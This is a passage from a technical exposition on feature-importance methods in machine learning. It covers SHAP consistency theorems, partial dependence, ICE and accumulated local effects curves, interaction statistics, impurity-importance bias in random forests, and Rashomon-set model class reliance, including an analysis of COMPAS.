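One might expect a global score that averages local ones to agree with them. Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022) write in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* that it would be confusing if age were crucial to a loan model overall but irrelevant to its prediction for every borrower. They require the global value of each group of features to be the average of its local values, and the global importance of each feature to be the average of its local importance scores.

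They prove that these demands conflict with the properties that define another score, marginal contribution importance (MCI), the most that a feature adds to any group of the others. Suppose that in half the cases, a feature adds 1 on its own and nothing alongside a second feature. In the other half, it adds nothing on its own and 1 alongside the second. Its local importance is 1 in every case, but its global importance is only 0.5, because on average it adds 0.5 both on its own and alongside the second feature.

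The conflict arises from taking a maximum, whereas the Shapley value takes an average. Covert and colleagues show that SAGE satisfies both demands when the local scores are SHAP values of the loss for single rows. Mean absolute SHAP averages the absolute values of the SHAP values instead, so a feature's score is not its share of any total. In the small example, the local values sum to the prediction, but their mean absolute values sum to 2.39, while the prediction's mean absolute value is 1.75.

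In a second theorem, Harel and colleagues require a feature's importance in the data to equal its importance in any model that predicts the target perfectly. This requirement is compatible with the properties of SHAP only if every group of features has a value of zero in the data. Their argument uses a person's height in centimetres and in inches. The two columns carry the same information, but one perfect model may use only the first and another only the second, so the two models rank the columns differently.

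This contradiction arises only if unused columns score zero, as they do with marginal filling. Conditional filling gives the two columns equal scores in both models, because those scores depend only on predictions for combinations of values that occur. So the theorem is another reason not to read marginal SHAP values as facts about the data, even when the model is perfect.

### Direction and uncertainty beside the ranking

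Even when the ranking is right, the length of a feature's bar doesn't show whether the feature tends to raise or lower the predictions. The sign of a single SHAP value doesn't show whether increasing the feature would raise the prediction, either. Kumar and colleagues give the example of the model $f = 2 - (x-1)^2$ and a person with $x = 1$. If $X$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average prediction is 0 and the person's is 2, so the SHAP value is 2. The person might conclude that a higher $x$ would raise the prediction further, but the prediction is already at its maximum.

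*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proposes publishing such information next to the ranking. The procedure selects the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP and fits a linear regression with these features to the model's predictions, after putting all of them on a common scale. The table lists each feature's SHAP score next to its regression coefficient, with a standard error, a confidence interval and a p-value. The table as a whole also has a fidelity score, which is the share of the variation in the predictions that the regression reproduces, and a stability score, which measures how little the coefficients change when the analyst resamples the rows.

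Kim and colleagues prove that importance and direction can come apart. One of their examples, with specific numbers, is the model

$$f = (x_1^2 - 1) + x_2,$$

where the two features are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. $X_1$ has a mean absolute SHAP of 0.97 and $X_2$ has 0.80. But $X_1$ raises the prediction at both ends of its range, so its coefficient in the regression is 0, while that of $X_2$ is 0.58. The fidelity is only one third, which tells the analyst that a straight line misses most of what the model does.

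The table's p-values don't account for the use of SHAP to select the features from the same model, which is why Kim and colleagues call them nominal. They concern the model's predictions, so a small p-value isn't evidence of an association with the real outcome. The stability figure comes from resampling rows while keeping the same trained model, so it doesn't show how much retraining the model would change the table.

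Selecting features by SHAP also lets a false zero keep an important feature out of the table. In the four-point example, a one-feature table would contain only $X_2$, although $X_1$ determines every prediction. Fidelity would then be zero, so the analyst would at least notice that something was missing.

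## Averages that cancel when features interact

A ranking has no directions, and a regression coefficient misses effects that aren't straight lines. Analysts therefore often add a curve that shows the model's average prediction at each value of a feature. Friedman introduced this curve, called partial dependence, in 2001. For temperature in the bicycle data, the analyst sets every day's temperature to 0 degrees, leaves the other features alone and averages the forest's predictions. She repeats this for 1 degree, 2 degrees and so on, and joins the averages. For feature $j$ and $N$ rows,

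$$\mathrm{PD}_j(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x, x_{i,-j}),$$

where $x_{i,-j}$ stands for the other features in row $i$.

A feature's partial dependence curve can be flat even when the feature affects almost every prediction. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent Gaussian features with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the model and the target both be the product $x_1x_2$. If the analyst sets $X_1$ to 2 in every row, the predictions are $2X_2$, which average 0. The average is also 0 at every other value of $X_1$, so the partial dependence of $X_1$ is zero everywhere. But increasing $X_1$ raises the prediction in every row where $X_2$ is positive and lowers it in every row where $X_2$ is negative, and these changes cancel in the average.

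Permutation importance detects the effect because squared errors can't cancel. Shuffling $X_1$ raises the loss from 0 to 2. SHAP values credit each feature with half of the effect. $X_1$ contributes nothing when it is added before $X_2$ and $x_1x_2$ when it is added after, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature a SHAP value of $\tfrac12 x_1x_2$.

### The curves behind the average

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed plotting one curve per row instead of the average. Each of these individual conditional expectation curves shows how the prediction for one row changes with the feature while the row's other values stay fixed. The partial dependence curve is their average. For the product, each curve is a straight line through the origin with slope $x_{i2}$, so the plot shows both rising and falling lines.

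In one simulation, the slope of $X_2$ was −5 when $X_3$ was negative and 5 otherwise. A gradient boosting model trained on 1,000 rows had a practically flat partial dependence curve for $X_2$, while the individual curves clearly split into a rising group and a falling group.

They found a similar pattern in data from a depression trial, where 156 patients received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The model's average prediction was about the same for both treatments. For individual patients, though, switching from therapy to the drug changed the predicted score by between −3 and +3 points on a standard depression scale, a range they call clinically significant. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

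A model can also show such differences when none exist. To check for this, Goldstein and colleagues generated 19 artificial datasets in which the treatment had the same effect on everyone, retrained the model on each, and hid the real plot among the 19 resulting plots. A viewer who guesses has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real one. The researchers considered it clearly identifiable, which is evidence of an interaction at the 5% level, although independent viewers would have made the test more convincing.

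Individual curves can also expose extrapolation if the analyst marks each row's actual value on its curve. In a model of white wine quality, the predicted score of many low-alcohol wines fell as pH increased and then rose again, but no data points lay on the rising part.

### Accumulating local effects

Partial dependence evaluates the model on the same unrealistic rows as free shuffling, such as January days with August temperatures. One could instead average the predictions only over rows where the feature's real value is close to $x$, but this mixes the effects of correlated features. In the small example, where $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ and $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.9, that average has a slope of 1.9 in $X_1$ because $X_2$ tends to rise with $X_1$.

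Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects, which avoid both problems by averaging changes in the prediction rather than predictions. (The journal version, written with Zhu, appeared in 2020.) For temperature, the analyst

1. divides the range of temperatures into intervals with roughly equal numbers of days;
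2. takes the days in one interval and predicts rentals for each of them twice, with the temperature at the upper and at the lower end of the interval and everything else unchanged;
3. averages the differences between the two predictions over the days in that interval;
4. adds up these averages from the coldest interval to the warmest;
5. shifts the resulting curve so that its average over the data is zero.

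With $z_0, z_1, \dots$ for the ends of the intervals, $n_k$ for the number of rows in interval $k$, and $k(x)$ for the interval that contains $x$, the curve is

$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{interval } k} \big[f(z_k, x_{i,-j}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,-j})\big] - \text{constant}.$$

A January day now moves only between neighbouring winter temperatures. The effects of other features cancel within each difference, so the slope in the small example is 1, as it should be. The method also takes less computing, because it needs two predictions per row however many intervals there are, whereas partial dependence at 50 values needs 50. *BRP-GABLE* (2026) used 20 intervals for each continuous feature.

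Apley tested the method on 200 points scattered closely around a diagonal, with the target $X_1 + X_2^2$. Over 50 repetitions with a neural network, the accumulated curves were always close to the true straight line and parabola. The partial dependence curves were often too inaccurate to be useful.

### What each curve answers

If the features in the product have a correlation of 0.9, the partial dependence of $X_1$ is still flat, because it averages over all values of $X_2$ regardless of $X_1$. The accumulated curve isn't. A small increase in $X_1$ changes the prediction by $x_2$ per unit, and the average of $X_2$ among rows with $X_1 = z$ is $0.9z$. Adding up these slopes gives $0.45x^2$, and centring the curve gives

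$$\mathrm{ALE}_1(x) = 0.45\,(x^2 - 1).$$

(Apley's preprint prints a curve twice as steep, which doesn't follow from its own definition.)

| Model | Correlation of $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Partial dependence of $X_1$ | Accumulated local effects of $X_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ | 0.9 | $x$ | $x$ |
| $x_1x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 0.9 | 0 | $0.45(x^2-1)$ |
| $\tfrac12(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$ | 0.9 | $\tfrac12(x^2-1)$ | $\tfrac12(x^2-1)$ |
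| $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2)^2$ | 0.9 | $x + \tfrac12(x^2-1)$ | $x + 0.05(x^2-1)$ |

The partial dependence curves are also centred. The third and fourth models make similar predictions on real rows, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are close together. Their accumulated curves are nearly the same, but their partial dependence curves are very different. The last model, $g$, has an extra term that hardly matters on real rows, yet its partial dependence curve falls until $x$ reaches −1 and then rises. This would badly mislead someone who wanted to learn about the data.

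A partial dependence curve shows, for each value of a feature, what the model would predict on average if every row had that value. An accumulated local effects curve shows how predictions change over small steps in the feature, using only rows whose values are already close to each step. Without causal assumptions, neither curve shows what would happen if somebody changed the feature in the real world.

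Accumulated local effects don't prevent cancellation, since both curves in the second row of the table are flat when the features are independent. Apley considers it unclear which curve is more meaningful for a product of correlated features, and warns against interpreting a single feature's effect in isolation when interactions are strong.

### When the steps leave the data

Accumulated local effects need intervals that are narrow relative to how much the feature varies given the other features. In 1,000 rows of the small example, 20 intervals contain 50 rows each. The middle intervals are about 0.13 wide, while the standard deviation of $X_1$ given $X_2$ is 0.44, so the steps stay near the data. But the last interval runs from about 1.6 to the largest value, which is typically above 3. Moving a row to the upper end of that interval can put $X_1$ more than three of these standard deviations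 from the value that $X_2$ predicts. At a correlation of 0.99, even the middle intervals are about as wide as the standard deviation of $X_1$ given $X_2$.

Narrower intervals contain fewer rows, which makes their averages noisier. The errors also accumulate, since an error in one interval shifts the later part of the curve relative to the earlier part. The bicycle data covers 731 days, so 20 intervals would have about 37 days each, and 100 intervals only about 7.

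When one feature is an exact copy of another, any step in only one of them, however small, produces a point outside the data. For $f = x_1 - x_2$ with $X_2 = X_1$, the accumulated curve of $X_1$ is a straight line with slope 1, although the model predicts 0 on every real row.

### One number for two kinds of effect

An importance score combines a feature's own effect with its interactions. One example is the function $x_1 + x_1x_2$ from *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025), where $X_1$ has an effect of its own and $X_2$ acts only through its interaction with $X_1$. The table compares this function with a plain sum and with the product, for independent features and models that predict perfectly.

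| Model | Permutation importance of $X_1$ | Permutation importance of $X_2$ | Mean absolute SHAP of $X_1$ | Mean absolute SHAP of $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 2 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| $x_1 + x_1x_2$ | 4 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

The permutation importance of $X_2$ is 2 in all three models, although $X_2$ acts alone in the first and only through an interaction in the others. In the last model, the interaction contributes 2 of the 4 points in $X_1$'s score and all of $X_2$'s score, so permutation importance counts it twice. Mean absolute SHAP divides the interaction between the features, but $X_1$'s score in the last model is practically the same as it would be without the interaction.

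Shuffling both features as a pair can reveal the difference. For the sum, this raises the loss by 4, the total of the two separate scores, but for the product it raises the loss by only 2. The comparison is reliable only if the features are independent, because correlation also makes the joint score differ from that total.

### Measuring the interaction

Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic, from 2008, measures how much of the joint effect of two features is an interaction. It compares the partial dependence on both features at once with the sum of the two separate curves:

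$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_i \big[\mathrm{PD}_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik}) - \mathrm{PD}_j(x_{ij}) - \mathrm{PD}_k(x_{ik})\big]^2}{\sum_i \mathrm{PD}_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik})^2},$$

with all curves centred. The result is 0 for the sum, 1 for the product and 0.5 for $x_1 + x_1x_2$.

Because the statistic uses partial dependence, extrapolation can distort it. For the model $g$ and a correlation of 0.9, it equals 0.47, which would suggest that nearly half of the pair's joint effect is an interaction. On real rows, however, the extra term accounts for about 0.5% of that effect's variance. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) warns that interaction measures can mislead when features are strongly correlated, and offers plots that show these correlations next to the curves.

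Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, tested the statistic on simulated functions of eight features with known interactions. The statistic ranked the interacting pairs first for the true functions and for random forests, but only 54% of the top-ranked pairs really interacted for boosted trees, and only 15% for neural networks. One likely reason is that the statistic is a share of the pair's effect, so when two features have almost no effect, small irregularities in the fitted model can make up most of that effect and produce a high value. Measures based on Shapley values, averaged over individual predictions, ranked the true pairs first for every model.

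### Splitting the data into regions

An analyst who knows that effects differ between rows can split the data into regions where the effects are more uniform and draw a separate curve for each region. Herbinger and colleagues published a method in 2024 that looks for regions where effects vary little due to interactions. In Goldstein and colleagues' simulation, a single split at $X_3 = 0$ is enough to replace the flat curve of $X_2$ with two lines with slopes of −5 and 5.

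Splitting can't fully solve the problem for the product, because the slope of $X_1$ changes continuously with $X_2$. Splitting at $X_2 = 0$ gives average slopes of −0.80 and 0.80 and removes about 64% of the variance in the slopes. Splitting at the quartiles of $X_2$ removes about 86%. With more regions, each curve describes its rows better, but each is based on fewer rows and there are more curves to read.

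### Can an additive model match the black box?

Enouen and Liu propose a practical test for whether SHAP values adequately describe a model. The analyst trains an additive model on the same data, which predicts with a sum of one curve per feature,

$$f(x) = c + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d),$$

and so can't represent interactions. If it matches the black box's accuracy, they consider SHAP explanations generally trustworthy on that dataset. If it doesn't, the analyst should be wary of them.

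They applied the test to three tasks, and also trained additive models that included selected interactions.

| Task | Unrestricted network | Additive model | Additive model with selected interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bicycle rentals (unexplained variation) | 6.6% | 17.4% | 6.2% |
| Tree types from terrain (accuracy) | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species from photographs (accuracy) | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

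In the bicycle data, the hour and the type of day interact strongly, because people keep different schedules on working days and weekends. (The daily version of the data doesn't include the hour.) For the photographs, the additive model adds up the contributions of small image patches. Even with interactions allowed within three-by-three blocks of patches, it performed far worse than the network. Enouen and Liu acknowledge that a better additive design might narrow this gap, so a failed test can also reflect poor training.

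Passing the test guarantees less when features are correlated. Enouen and Liu prove that SHAP with conditional filling can answer every question about a class of models only if the class has no interactions, but they count terms that arise from correlation alone as interactions. In the small example, the model is a plain sum and passes perfectly, yet conditional filling creates the term $-0.9(x_1 + x_2)$. SHAP gives half of this term to each feature, so the SHAP value of $X_1$ contains $-0.45x_2$. The product nearly passes at a correlation of 0.9, where the best additive model explains 98.9% of its variance, compared with none when the features are independent.

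This also casts doubt on Enouen and Liu's explanation of the accuracy gap on the tree data, which they attribute to overlap between altitude and soil type. Overlap alone does not prevent an additive model from fitting the data well, so the gap more likely comes from real interactions or from differences in training.

### Standalone and interaction effects

Oh's study separates a feature's standalone effect on an individual prediction from its in-context effect. The standalone effect is the average change in the prediction when rows drawn from the training data receive the explained row's value for that feature. The in-context effect is the average change when the explained row keeps its own value instead of taking one from a drawn row. The difference between the two is the interaction effect. For the product of independent features, the standalone effect of $X_1$ is 0, the in-context effect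 is $x_1x_2$, and the SHAP value is halfway between them.

In a random forest that predicts medical insurance charges, smoking had an average in-context effect of 8,207 dollars and an average standalone effect of 7,776 dollars, ignoring signs. These averages are similar even though smoking interacts strongly with the other features. The other features increased the effect of smoking by an average of 7,198 dollars for seven smokers with a body mass index of 30 or more, but reduced it by 8,804 dollars for smokers below 30. An earlier version of the work reported almost no standalone effect of smoking because it credited a feature only if that feature alone matched the full model's accuracy.

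Oh also sorts features by how they act, for example whether they act alone, are amplified by other features or are made redundant by them. Across four datasets, 45–57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels. This comparison left out features with no relevant effect and uncertain labels.

All these effects depend on how the analyst draws the replacement values. Oh compared marginal filling with conditional filling, which draws values from similar training rows. For random forests on six datasets, with 20 predictions each, Kendall's τ between the two rankings (1 if identical, about 0 if unrelated) ranged from 0.47 to 0.82. At 0.47, the two methods put about 73% of feature pairs in the same order. On average, they shared between 50% and 93% of their top three features, with 50–67% for the daily bicycle data.

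The largest changes affected strongly correlated features, such as latitude and longitude in Californian house prices. Oh recommends reporting both versions in such cases. The conditional version measured similarity using only the two features most correlated with the one being replaced, and this approximation may have caused some of the changes.

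## How the fitted model shapes the score

All the scores so far are computed by probing a finished model from outside. Libraries for tree-based models also offer impurity importance, which is computed from the training process itself, and many report it by default. It is called Gini importance when the task is to predict a class. It takes almost no extra computation because training already produces the numbers it needs.

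A decision tree grows by repeatedly splitting a cell of training rows into two smaller cells, such as the days below and above 15 degrees. At each step, the procedure tries the possible cuts on the candidate features and keeps the one that reduces impurity most. For a numerical target, impurity is the variance of the target within the cell. For a class label it is usually the Gini impurity, the probability that two random rows from the cell belong to different classes. The importance of feature $j$ in one tree is the total reduction from all the splits on that feature:

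$$\mathrm{MDI}_j = \sum_{A \text{ split on } j} p_A\Big[I(A) - \tfrac{n_L}{n_A}I(A_L) - \tfrac{n_R}{n_A}I(A_R)\Big].$$

Here $p_A$ is the share of all rows that fall into cell $A$, $I$ is the impurity, $A_L$ and $A_R$ are the two new cells, and $n_A$, $n_L$ and $n_R$ are the row counts of $A$, $A_L$ and $A_R$. MDI stands for "mean decrease in impurity". A forest's score is the average of its trees' scores.

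### What impurity importance adds up to

People used this score for years before anyone could say what it estimates. Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, proved that the sum of all the features' scores, divided by the variance of the target, equals the share of that variance which the tree explains. In the small example, the target has a variance of 5.8, of which 1 is noise, so the scores of a forest that has learned $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ total 4.8. $X_3$ is independent of the other two features and doesn't interact with them, so it gets 1. $X_1$ and $X_2$ share the remaining 3.8. A single tree may divide this unevenly, but by symmetry each feature averages 1.9 over many trees. These scores equal the SAGE values.

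A feature's score has a clear meaning if the features are independent and don't interact. Scornet shows that it then approaches the variance of the feature's own contribution to the target. If the target is a linear function of the features, this variance equals the feature's squared coefficient times its variance, which is half its permutation importance.

When features interact, the score can depend on which feature the tree uses first. In the XOR example, a first split on $X_1$ leaves both new cells evenly mixed, so $X_1$ scores zero. The next splits, on $X_2$, remove all the impurity. A tree that starts with $X_2$ reverses the scores, although the two trees make identical predictions. Only an average over many trees gives the two features equal scores, and Scornet describes importance as intrinsically ill-defined when features interact or depend on each other.

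Scornet also warns against fully grown trees, in which every final cell contains a single row. Such trees explain all the variance in their training data. In the small example, their scores would total about 5.8 instead of 4.8, and the extra 1 comes from fitting noise.

### Features with many values win by chance

Some features receive more than their share of this credit. A binary feature can split the rows in only one way. A continuous feature with 120 distinct values offers 119 possible splits, and an unordered feature with $k$ categories offers $2^{k-1}-1$, which is 7 for four categories and 524,287 for twenty. Since the tree keeps the best split it finds, a feature with more possible splits has more chances to look useful by luck.

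The effect is large in small samples. Suppose the target is a coin toss and the data has 120 rows. Splitting on an unrelated binary feature reduces the impurity by about 0.8% on average. An unrelated feature with 20 categories has about six rows per category, and some categories will contain more heads than others by chance. A split that puts the categories with more heads on one side reduces the impurity by roughly 10%.

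Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, ran 1,000 simulations with 120 rows and five features. One feature was continuous and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. When none was related to the target, Gini importance still strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories. They then made the binary feature informative by setting the probability of a positive outcome to 30% in one category and 70% in the other. Its Gini importance rose only slightly, and the score failed to identify it as the informative feature.

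Permutation importance did better. Its average for unrelated features was close to zero, as it should be. But across simulated datasets, its values varied most for the feature with 20 categories. Trees use such a feature more often and nearer the top, so shuffling it changes more predictions, which can raise or lower accuracy. An irrelevant feature can therefore rank first in a single dataset. The table shows how often the informative binary feature had the highest permutation importance, first with the standard R package and then with an alternative that Strobl and colleagues recommend.

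| Probability of a positive outcome in the two categories | Standard forest | Alternative forest |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19% | 37% |
| 40% and 60% | 41% | 73% |
| 35% and 65% | 70% | 94% |
| 30% and 70% | 93% | 99% |

Guessing among five features would succeed 20% of the time, so with the weakest effect the standard forest did no better than guessing. *Permutation feature importance*, a documentation page for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, states that permutation importance doesn't share the bias of impurity importance. In these simulations, the average permutation importance didn't show that bias, but the spread did.

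The alternative forest chooses the feature to split on with a significance test that accounts for the number of categories. It also trains each tree on a random 63% of the rows, drawn without replacement. Standard forests draw rows with replacement, so some rows appear two or three times, and Strobl and colleagues found that these repeats exaggerate chance associations. In 1,000 simulated datasets with unrelated features, the p-values of an ordinary independence test were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. After resampling with replacement, they shifted towards zero, and the shift was larger for features with more categories.

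More data weakens the bias. According to *Understanding Random Forests* (2014), with unlimited data, a feature has zero impurity importance if it gives no information about the target, whatever other features are known. But without further conditions on the impurity measure, a relevant feature may also score zero.

### Subtracting the luck

One can also estimate how much of a score is due to chance and subtract that amount. In 2008, Sandri and Zuccolotto proposed adding a shuffled copy of every feature to the dataset. A copy has the same number of distinct values as the original but no relation to the target, so any importance it receives is due to chance. They trained the forest up to 300 times, with new copies each time, and averaged the differences between each feature's score and its copy's score. Training that many forests takes too long for large genetic datasets.

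Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, do the same within a single forest. They randomly reorder the rows once, before training. At each split, the tree draws candidate features from both the originals and their reordered versions. Splitting on an original feature adds to its score, and splitting on its reordered version subtracts from it. If the feature is unrelated to the target, the additions and subtractions are equal on average, so the score centres on zero.

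The correction was tested in a million simulations, each with 100 rows and ten unrelated features that had between 2 and 30 categories. The ordinary score rose with the number of categories, while the corrected one stayed centred on zero for all ten features. On a dataset with 380,157 genetic variants from 364 people, training a forest took about 7 minutes with the ordinary score, about 9 minutes with the corrected one, and about 6 hours with permutation importance.

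Nembrini and colleagues recommend the corrected score as a general replacement for both impurity and permutation importance. This goes further than their evidence, because they removed the correlations from the data before comparing how well the scores detect real effects. They acknowledge that the corrected score's behaviour with correlated features needs more study. They also advise growing a separate forest for prediction, because splits on reordered features can make the forest used for the score less accurate.

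### Gain, cover and split count

Gradient boosting libraries often offer several scores of this type. Gain is the reduction in loss from a feature's splits, much like impurity importance. Cover is the number of rows that pass through those splits, and the split count is how often the trees split on the feature.

These scores can rank the same features in opposite orders. Suppose the target is $4B + T$, where $B$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and $T$ is an independent temperature on a scale from 0 to 1. A tree trained on 1,000 rows splits first on $B$, then cuts each half of the data into four equal ranges of $T$.

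| Score | $B$ | $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 4 | 0.08 |
| Split count | 1 | 6 |
| Total cover | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Average cover per split | 1,000 | 333 |

$B$ accounts for nearly all the variation in the target, but the tree needs only one split to capture its effect. It needs many splits to follow the gradual effect of $T$, even though $T$ matters little. A chart titled "feature importance" could show either feature far ahead, depending on the score, so it needs a label naming the score used. In simulations by Strobl and colleagues, the split count for standard forests also favoured features with many categories and failed to single out the informative feature.

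### Models that fit badly

A score can describe the model correctly but reveal little about the data if the model has missed the pattern. Suppose the target is $X_1^2$ and $X_1$ is Gaussian with mean 0. The best straight line through these data is flat, so $X_1$ has a permutation importance of 0 in a linear regression, although it completely determines the target. The scikit-learn documentation warns that a feature with a low score in a weak model could be highly predictive in a better one.

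Underfitting can also change a ranking without setting any score to zero. Many training procedures shrink a model's weights to prevent overfitting. If shrinkage halved all three weights in the small example, the loss would rise from 1 to 2.2. The permutation importance would be 1.45 for $X_1$ and $X_2$ but 1 for $X_3$, so the three-way tie would disappear even though the weights would still be equal.

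Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, compared three models on simulated data with the target

$$Y = X_1^2 + X_2 - 5X_1X_2 + \varepsilon.$$

A linear regression had high error on both the training data and new data, because it can't represent the curve or the interaction. A random forest had low error on the training data but much higher error on new data, and its partial dependence curves were jagged. A support vector machine, which can fit smooth curves, had low error on both and came closest to the true curves. With real data, the true curves and the lowest achievable error are unknown, so an analyst can establish that one model predicts better than another, but not that it has learned everything there is to learn.

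### Memorised noise

Overfitting creates the opposite problem, because scores computed on the training data count memorised noise as importance. For example, if 20 features and a target are all independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, a least-squares regression fitted to 30 rows has an average loss of only 0.3 on those rows. Its average loss rises to about 3.6 on new rows, compared with about 1 for always predicting the mean.

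None of the 20 features can predict the target, but on the training rows each feature's permutation importance averages 0.225, for a total of 4.5. On new rows, each feature's score averages zero for the same model. The model fitted the noise in the training rows, and shuffling a feature there destroys that fit. Shuffling has no such effect on new rows because their noise is different.

Molnar and colleagues ran a similar test with gradient boosting, 20 uniformly distributed features and an unrelated target. Permutation importance on new data correctly showed that all the features were irrelevant to accuracy. Mean absolute SHAP was positive for the features the model used, because its predictions depended on them. Computing SHAP values on new rows doesn't change this, because the calculation doesn't use the target.

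The scikit-learn documentation suggests that features that score high on the training data but low on held-out data may be causing the model to overfit. Impurity importance in its usual form can't support this comparison because it is calculated from the same rows that determined the splits.

### Many good models

Good accuracy on new data still doesn't settle the ranking, because very different models can be about equally accurate. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. In the small example, a rival to $f$ is

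$$r = 2x_1 + x_3.$$

The second model ignores $X_2$ and uses $X_1$ in its place. Its error is the noise plus $X_2 - X_1$. That difference has a variance of 0.2, so the loss is only 1.2, compared with 1 for the first model. But shuffling $X_1$ now raises the loss to 8.8. The permutation importance of $X_1$ is therefore 7.6, compared with 2 in the first model, and that of $X_2$ is 0. On a test set of 100 rows, the difference in loss between the two models would be only about twice its standard error.

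A procedure that favours models with few features might well produce a model like $r$. An analyst who saw only $r$ would conclude that $X_2$ is useless, while one who saw only the equally accurate model $2x_2 + x_3$ would conclude the same about $X_1$.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose reporting the range of scores over all good models instead of the score of one. The analyst chooses a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most $\epsilon$ above that of the reference:

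$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}L(f) \le \mathbb{E}L(f_{\text{ref}}) + \epsilon\}.$$

A feature's model class reliance is the range from its lowest to its highest importance across the set of models that predict well. If even the highest value is small, no good model depends much on the feature, and the analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the lowest value is large, every good model depends heavily on the feature.

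For the small example, one can work out the ranges for all linear models with a loss of at most 1.2.

| Shuffled | Score under $f$ | Score under $r$ | Range over good models |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 2 | 7.6 | 0 to 7.6 |
| $X_2$ | 2 | 0 | 0 to 7.6 |
| $X_3$ | 2 | 2 | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ together | 7.6 | 7.6 | 5.9 to 9.3 |

No good model can do without $X_3$, or without the pair, but each member of the pair is dispensable.

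The ranges depend on the tolerance, which is a matter of judgement. With a maximum loss of 1.02, the range for $X_1$ shrinks to between 1.0 and 3.4. The ranges also depend on the class of models and can be hard to compute. Fisher and colleagues give procedures for linear models and for a family of smooth functions, but describe the problem as unsolved for neural networks.

### A range for a secret formula

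Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Its formula is secret, and its treatment of race is disputed. Using public records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, they trained models to predict the tool's score for violent reoffending from race, sex, age, the number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony. They trained the reference model on 500 defendants and estimated importance on the remaining 2,873. They counted a model as good if its loss was within about 10% of the reference model's.

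Importance here is the model's loss after shuffling the features divided by its loss before, so a score of 1 means the model doesn't rely on those features at all.

| Features shuffled together | Reference model | Range over good models | 95% interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

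In the reference model, shuffling race and sex raises the loss by 9%. Across equally acceptable models, the increase ranges from zero, in models that don't use these features at all, to 56%. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role in the COMPAS score and matter less than the other three features. The ranges for the two groups of features don't overlap, which supports the comparison, but their 95% intervals overlap slightly, between loss ratios of 1.62 and 1.73.

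The conclusion about COMPAS itself also assumes that at least one good model in the class relies on each group of features as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unrecorded substitutes for them. Nobody can check this without the formula. The upper limit of 3.61 is the highest value that any model in the class can reach, good or bad, so COMPAS may rely on age and criminal record more than the table suggests.

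Models that people can read directly can also disagree about how much a feature matters. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained several additive models on COMPAS data to predict reoffending itself. In one model, the length of a defendant's stay in jail had no effect on predicted risk, while in another with similar accuracy, risk rose steeply with it.

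Chang and colleagues also found that a small difference in overall loss can hide a larger one for a small group. Removing race from one of their models raised the loss by 0.1% overall but by 6% for Asian defendants. There were only 31 Asian defendants, so the 6% figure is uncertain. Still, a tolerance based on average loss will allow models that don't use a feature relevant to few people.

### Averaging over models and datasets

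A range gives the same weight to a typical good model as to the most extreme one. An alternative is to average importance over the good models. In the small example, the average is about 2.3 for $X_1$ and $X_2$ and 2 for $X_3$ when every combination of coefficients with a loss of at most 1.2 gets equal weight. This is close to the three-way tie under $f$, but it doesn't show that the scores of $X_1$ range from 0 to 7.6. The average also depends on how the models are weighted.

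The set of good models also changes with the data. Donnelly and colleagues' Rashomon importance distribution (2023) accounts for both the variation among good models and the variation in the data. The analyst resamples the dataset many times, finds the good models for each sample, and records the distribution of a feature's importance across all of them. This distribution shows how much the importance varies, but it still depends on the class of models and the tolerance for counting a model as good.

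Repeated splitting and retraining, which *xplainfi* automates, is less demanding but covers only the models the training procedure tends to produce. In the small example, least squares will almost never return $r$, no matter how often the analyst resamples a large dataset.

### What an error bar leaves out

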